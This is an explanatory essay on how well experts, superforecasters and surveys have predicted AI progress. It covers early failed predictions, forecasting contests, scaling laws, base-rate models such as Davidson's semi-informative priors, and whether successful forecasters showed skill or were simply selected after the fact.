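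In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind the following year, estimated when roughly human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. His most likely year was 2025 and his average was 2028, with a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. He thought the main obstacle was no longer computing power but finding the right algorithms. He expected these to come from layered neural networks within about ten years, and he noted that graphics cards could train such networks around 100 times as fast as CPUs.

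This was a good description of where AI was heading, three years before AlexNet, although the networks he named mostly fell out of use. His hardware forecast was slightly too optimistic. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^18 operations a second by 2020, but none officially did so until Frontier in 2022.

Legg's AGI forecast is harder to score because people disagree about what counts as AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he later gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would be able to do the mental tasks most people can. He expected AI with the full range of human abilities three to six years after that.

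### Early promises and later surprises

Earlier forecasts by leading researchers had failed badly. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Moravec blamed the hardware. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful, but those available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions a second because funding had fallen and was split among more research groups. Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of notable systems did not stay flat, but they counted total operations, which a researcher could increase by running the same machine for days instead of minutes.

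By 1998 many experienced researchers had become so cautious that they expected human-level AI to take centuries. Because of the failed promises, they distrusted any forecast of rapid progress, including those with better evidence.

Few specialists expected the takeoff, judging by what they worked on. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the winner was the only leading entry that used a deep neural network, but a year later most teams used one. In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest comparable model anyone had announced. Google could easily have paid for such a model, but OpenAI's competitors took about a year to announce models of similar size, which suggests that most had not expected size to help so much.

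### Surveys and forecasting contests

In 2021, researchers began collecting forecasts with specific dates and numbers. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a forecasting contest on two benchmarks that year. On one of them, MATH, a set of competition math problems, the best model at the time scored about 7%. Forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records on political and economic questions, were furthest off. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

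Knowing the field wasn't enough to predict the takeoff, however. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a survey from mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, in which specialists expected that AI would need years before it could write a high-school history essay.

A larger tournament in 2022 included 169 superforecasters and specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on four measures of AI progress, while specialists gave 24.6%. Participants also expected clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to improve much faster than those technologies did, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their AI forecasts. Across all the scored questions, individual forecasters did no better than a program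 that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

More recent forecasts have also been mostly too low.

| Forecast | Made in | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% chance | July 2025 |
| Same | 2022 | Specialists | 8.6% chance | July 2025 |
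| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems | December 2024 | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | Experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

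The AI Digest survey had the best results. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast of the survey's 421 participants was close on most benchmarks, but about 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. The participants were unusual. They were recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Some knew that a new OpenAI model had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%, which made a later score of 40% easier to foresee.

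AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. In a survey of over 1,000 researchers, the estimated date for AI to solve one of them was 2054 (Todd, 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI published a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than two years after the survey.

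Another panel had been more optimistic. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. Reynolds reports in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the figure for 2030 was about 20%.

Forecasts were cautious partly because the panel's question required the Clay Institute to accept the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in Reynolds's interview, therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030. He was influenced most by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI solved one first, about 20 months after Hassabis's statement.

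Some forecasts have overestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and that things AI company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. His own forecasts underestimated progress, partly because he had placed some of them halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

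Experts still give late dates for AGI, with a median of 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, assuming it arrives this century. The survey's definition is demanding, since AI must beat nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. The survey's near-term forecast was out of date before the survey closed, because METR had already measured a model with a time horizon close to the one forecast for the end of the year.

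Forecasters also disagreed about when AI would match them at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* contrasts the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, with the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected it to take one or two. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI had matched superforecasters on one large set of questions by July 2026, and that an AI won a major forecasting contest in September.

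### Scaling laws

In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found a more exact way to forecast. They trained networks on increasing amounts of data for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. In each case, over a wide range, the error closely followed

error = a · D^(−b)

where D is the amount of training data and a and b are constants. The exponent b ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35, so ten times as much data cut the error by 15% in the slowest case and by 55% in the fastest. Changing the network's design moved the whole curve up or down but hardly changed b. (Gundlach and colleagues later found different exponents for the LSTM and the transformer, so this doesn't hold for every change of design.)

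Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended the approach to model size and compute in January 2020. They found that a language model's error was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, if the compute was divided well between larger models and more training. Ten times the compute therefore cut the error by about 11%. The pattern held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and GPT-3's error was close to the extrapolated curve a few months later. By 2023 OpenAI could predict GPT-4's error accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

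These laws made it less risky to spend millions of dollars on one training run. But they came too late to predict the takeoff in images and speech, and making predictions with them also requires a forecast of how much developers will spend.

They also don't predict what a model will be able to do once its error falls. OpenAI tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on adding three-digit numbers. The 13-billion-parameter version was right less than 10% of the time, and the full version about 80% of the time. The error in predicting text had fallen smoothly between the two, with no sign of such a large improvement in arithmetic.

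Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get every one right. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the task about 3% of the time (0.7^10). At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time. A forecaster who counts only finished tasks would see a sudden jump, but measuring single steps would show steady improvement.

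But the forecaster must first know which ability to measure and how many steps it requires. OpenAI used much smaller models to predict how well GPT-4 would do on many short programming problems. On another test, which asked whether a bet had been wise regardless of its result, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Base rates and research effort

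A forecaster can also ignore how AI works and ask how long ambitious research projects usually take. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, treats each year of AI research as a trial that might produce AGI. Nobody knows the chance of success per trial, but each failure is evidence that it is low. If the chance in the first year was 1/N, the chance in the next year after n failures is

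1 / (N + n)

and the chance of at least one success in the next k years is

k / (N + n + k − 1)

Pierre-Simon Laplace's classic rule for such problems sets N at 2. AI research began in 1956, so Davidson counts 64 failed years by the end of 2020. The rule then gives a 16/81, or about 20%, chance of AGI in the next 16 years, to the end of 2036. But it would also have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of AI research and 91% in the first ten, which is absurd for such a difficult project.

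Davidson therefore looked at how long other ambitious projects took and how often inventions have transformed work. He chose N = 300 as his central value, which gives 16/379, or about 4%. Defining trials by growth in the number of researchers or in compute, instead of by years, raises this to 8% or 15%, because both were growing quickly. His combined estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

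Davidson considers his arguments for N fairly weak. One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* rejected the idea of a clear-cut "first trial".

Davidson acknowledges the main objection, that the method leaves out how close AI already is to AGI. With N = 300, another five years without AGI would lower the estimated chance of AGI in the next year from 1/364 to 1/369, whatever AI had learned to do in the meantime.

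The method also cannot pick out a particular year. Suppose someone had used it at the start of 2009 to estimate the chance of a takeoff within five years, after 53 years without one. Even Laplace's generous rule would have given only 5/59, or 8.5%. That was a sensible estimate for an arbitrary five years, but the calculation leaves out cheap graphics cards and ImageNet.

### Skill or selection

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg are famous partly because the 2020s turned out to matter for AI. If 50 people each pick a year at random from the same century, about five will be within five years of the right answer, and people will remember only those five.

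In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Legg's dates of 2025 and 2028 fit that pattern. The forecasts by Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg are also weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because Moravec and Kurzweil extended much the same price trend, and Legg has said that he formed his view around 2001 after reading Kurzweil. Legg then helped build one of the leading AI companies, so he was partly working to make his own forecast come true.

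The case that Moravec was skilled rather than lucky is stronger because he published his reasoning. Anyone could separately check his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, the trend in computing prices, and his claim that AI follows hardware. The price trend held for another 24 years. Someone who had only made a lucky guess at the date would not have got those intermediate steps right. However, his brain estimate is still uncertain, and the hardware alone did not produce a machine that matches people when it arrived.

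Trends are also much easier to describe afterward than to predict. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the example of suspension bridges. The longest span grew from 176 meters in 1826 to 564 in 1929, an average of 3.8 meters a year. A forecaster who extended that line in 1929 would have expected about eight more meters by 1931, but the George Washington Bridge added more than 500. Someone who knows about that bridge can draw a curve that bends upward to meet it, but the forecaster had no reason to choose that curve in 1929.

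AI's training compute raises the same problem. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found that its doubling time had fallen from 21 months to about six around 2010. Two years into the new trend, a typical system would have used only about eight times as much compute as the old trend implied. Systems from a single year differed by more than that. Of the five systems from 2010 in Epoch AI's table, the largest used at least 30 times as much compute as any of the others. So in 2012, even someone with perfect records could hardly have told a takeoff from a few unusually large experiments.

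### The decade, the method and the year

The decade of the takeoff was the easiest part to predict. In 1997, a supercomputer roughly as fast as AlexNet's two graphics cards cost about $50 million. The cards together cost about $1,000, so the price of that much computing power had to halve 15.6 times. Halving every 12 to 18 months, it would have fallen that far between about 2013 and 2020. Extrapolating from this one price would have worked fairly well because cheaper transistors also helped produce the online photographs that the networks needed. But nobody in 1997 knew that a trillion operations a second would be enough for neural networks to beat other methods.

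The method was harder to predict. Moravec expected learning from large datasets, and Legg expected layered neural networks combined with trial and error. Both were right about the general direction, but neither said that a program trained mainly to predict the next word would learn to write essays and computer code. Even in 2020, after Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, few companies acted as if they expected this.

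Nobody could have predicted the year with much confidence, because it depended on how many people bought video games, when Li's team found a cheap way to label photographs, and whether Hinton's students entered a contest whose results had been disappointing the year before.
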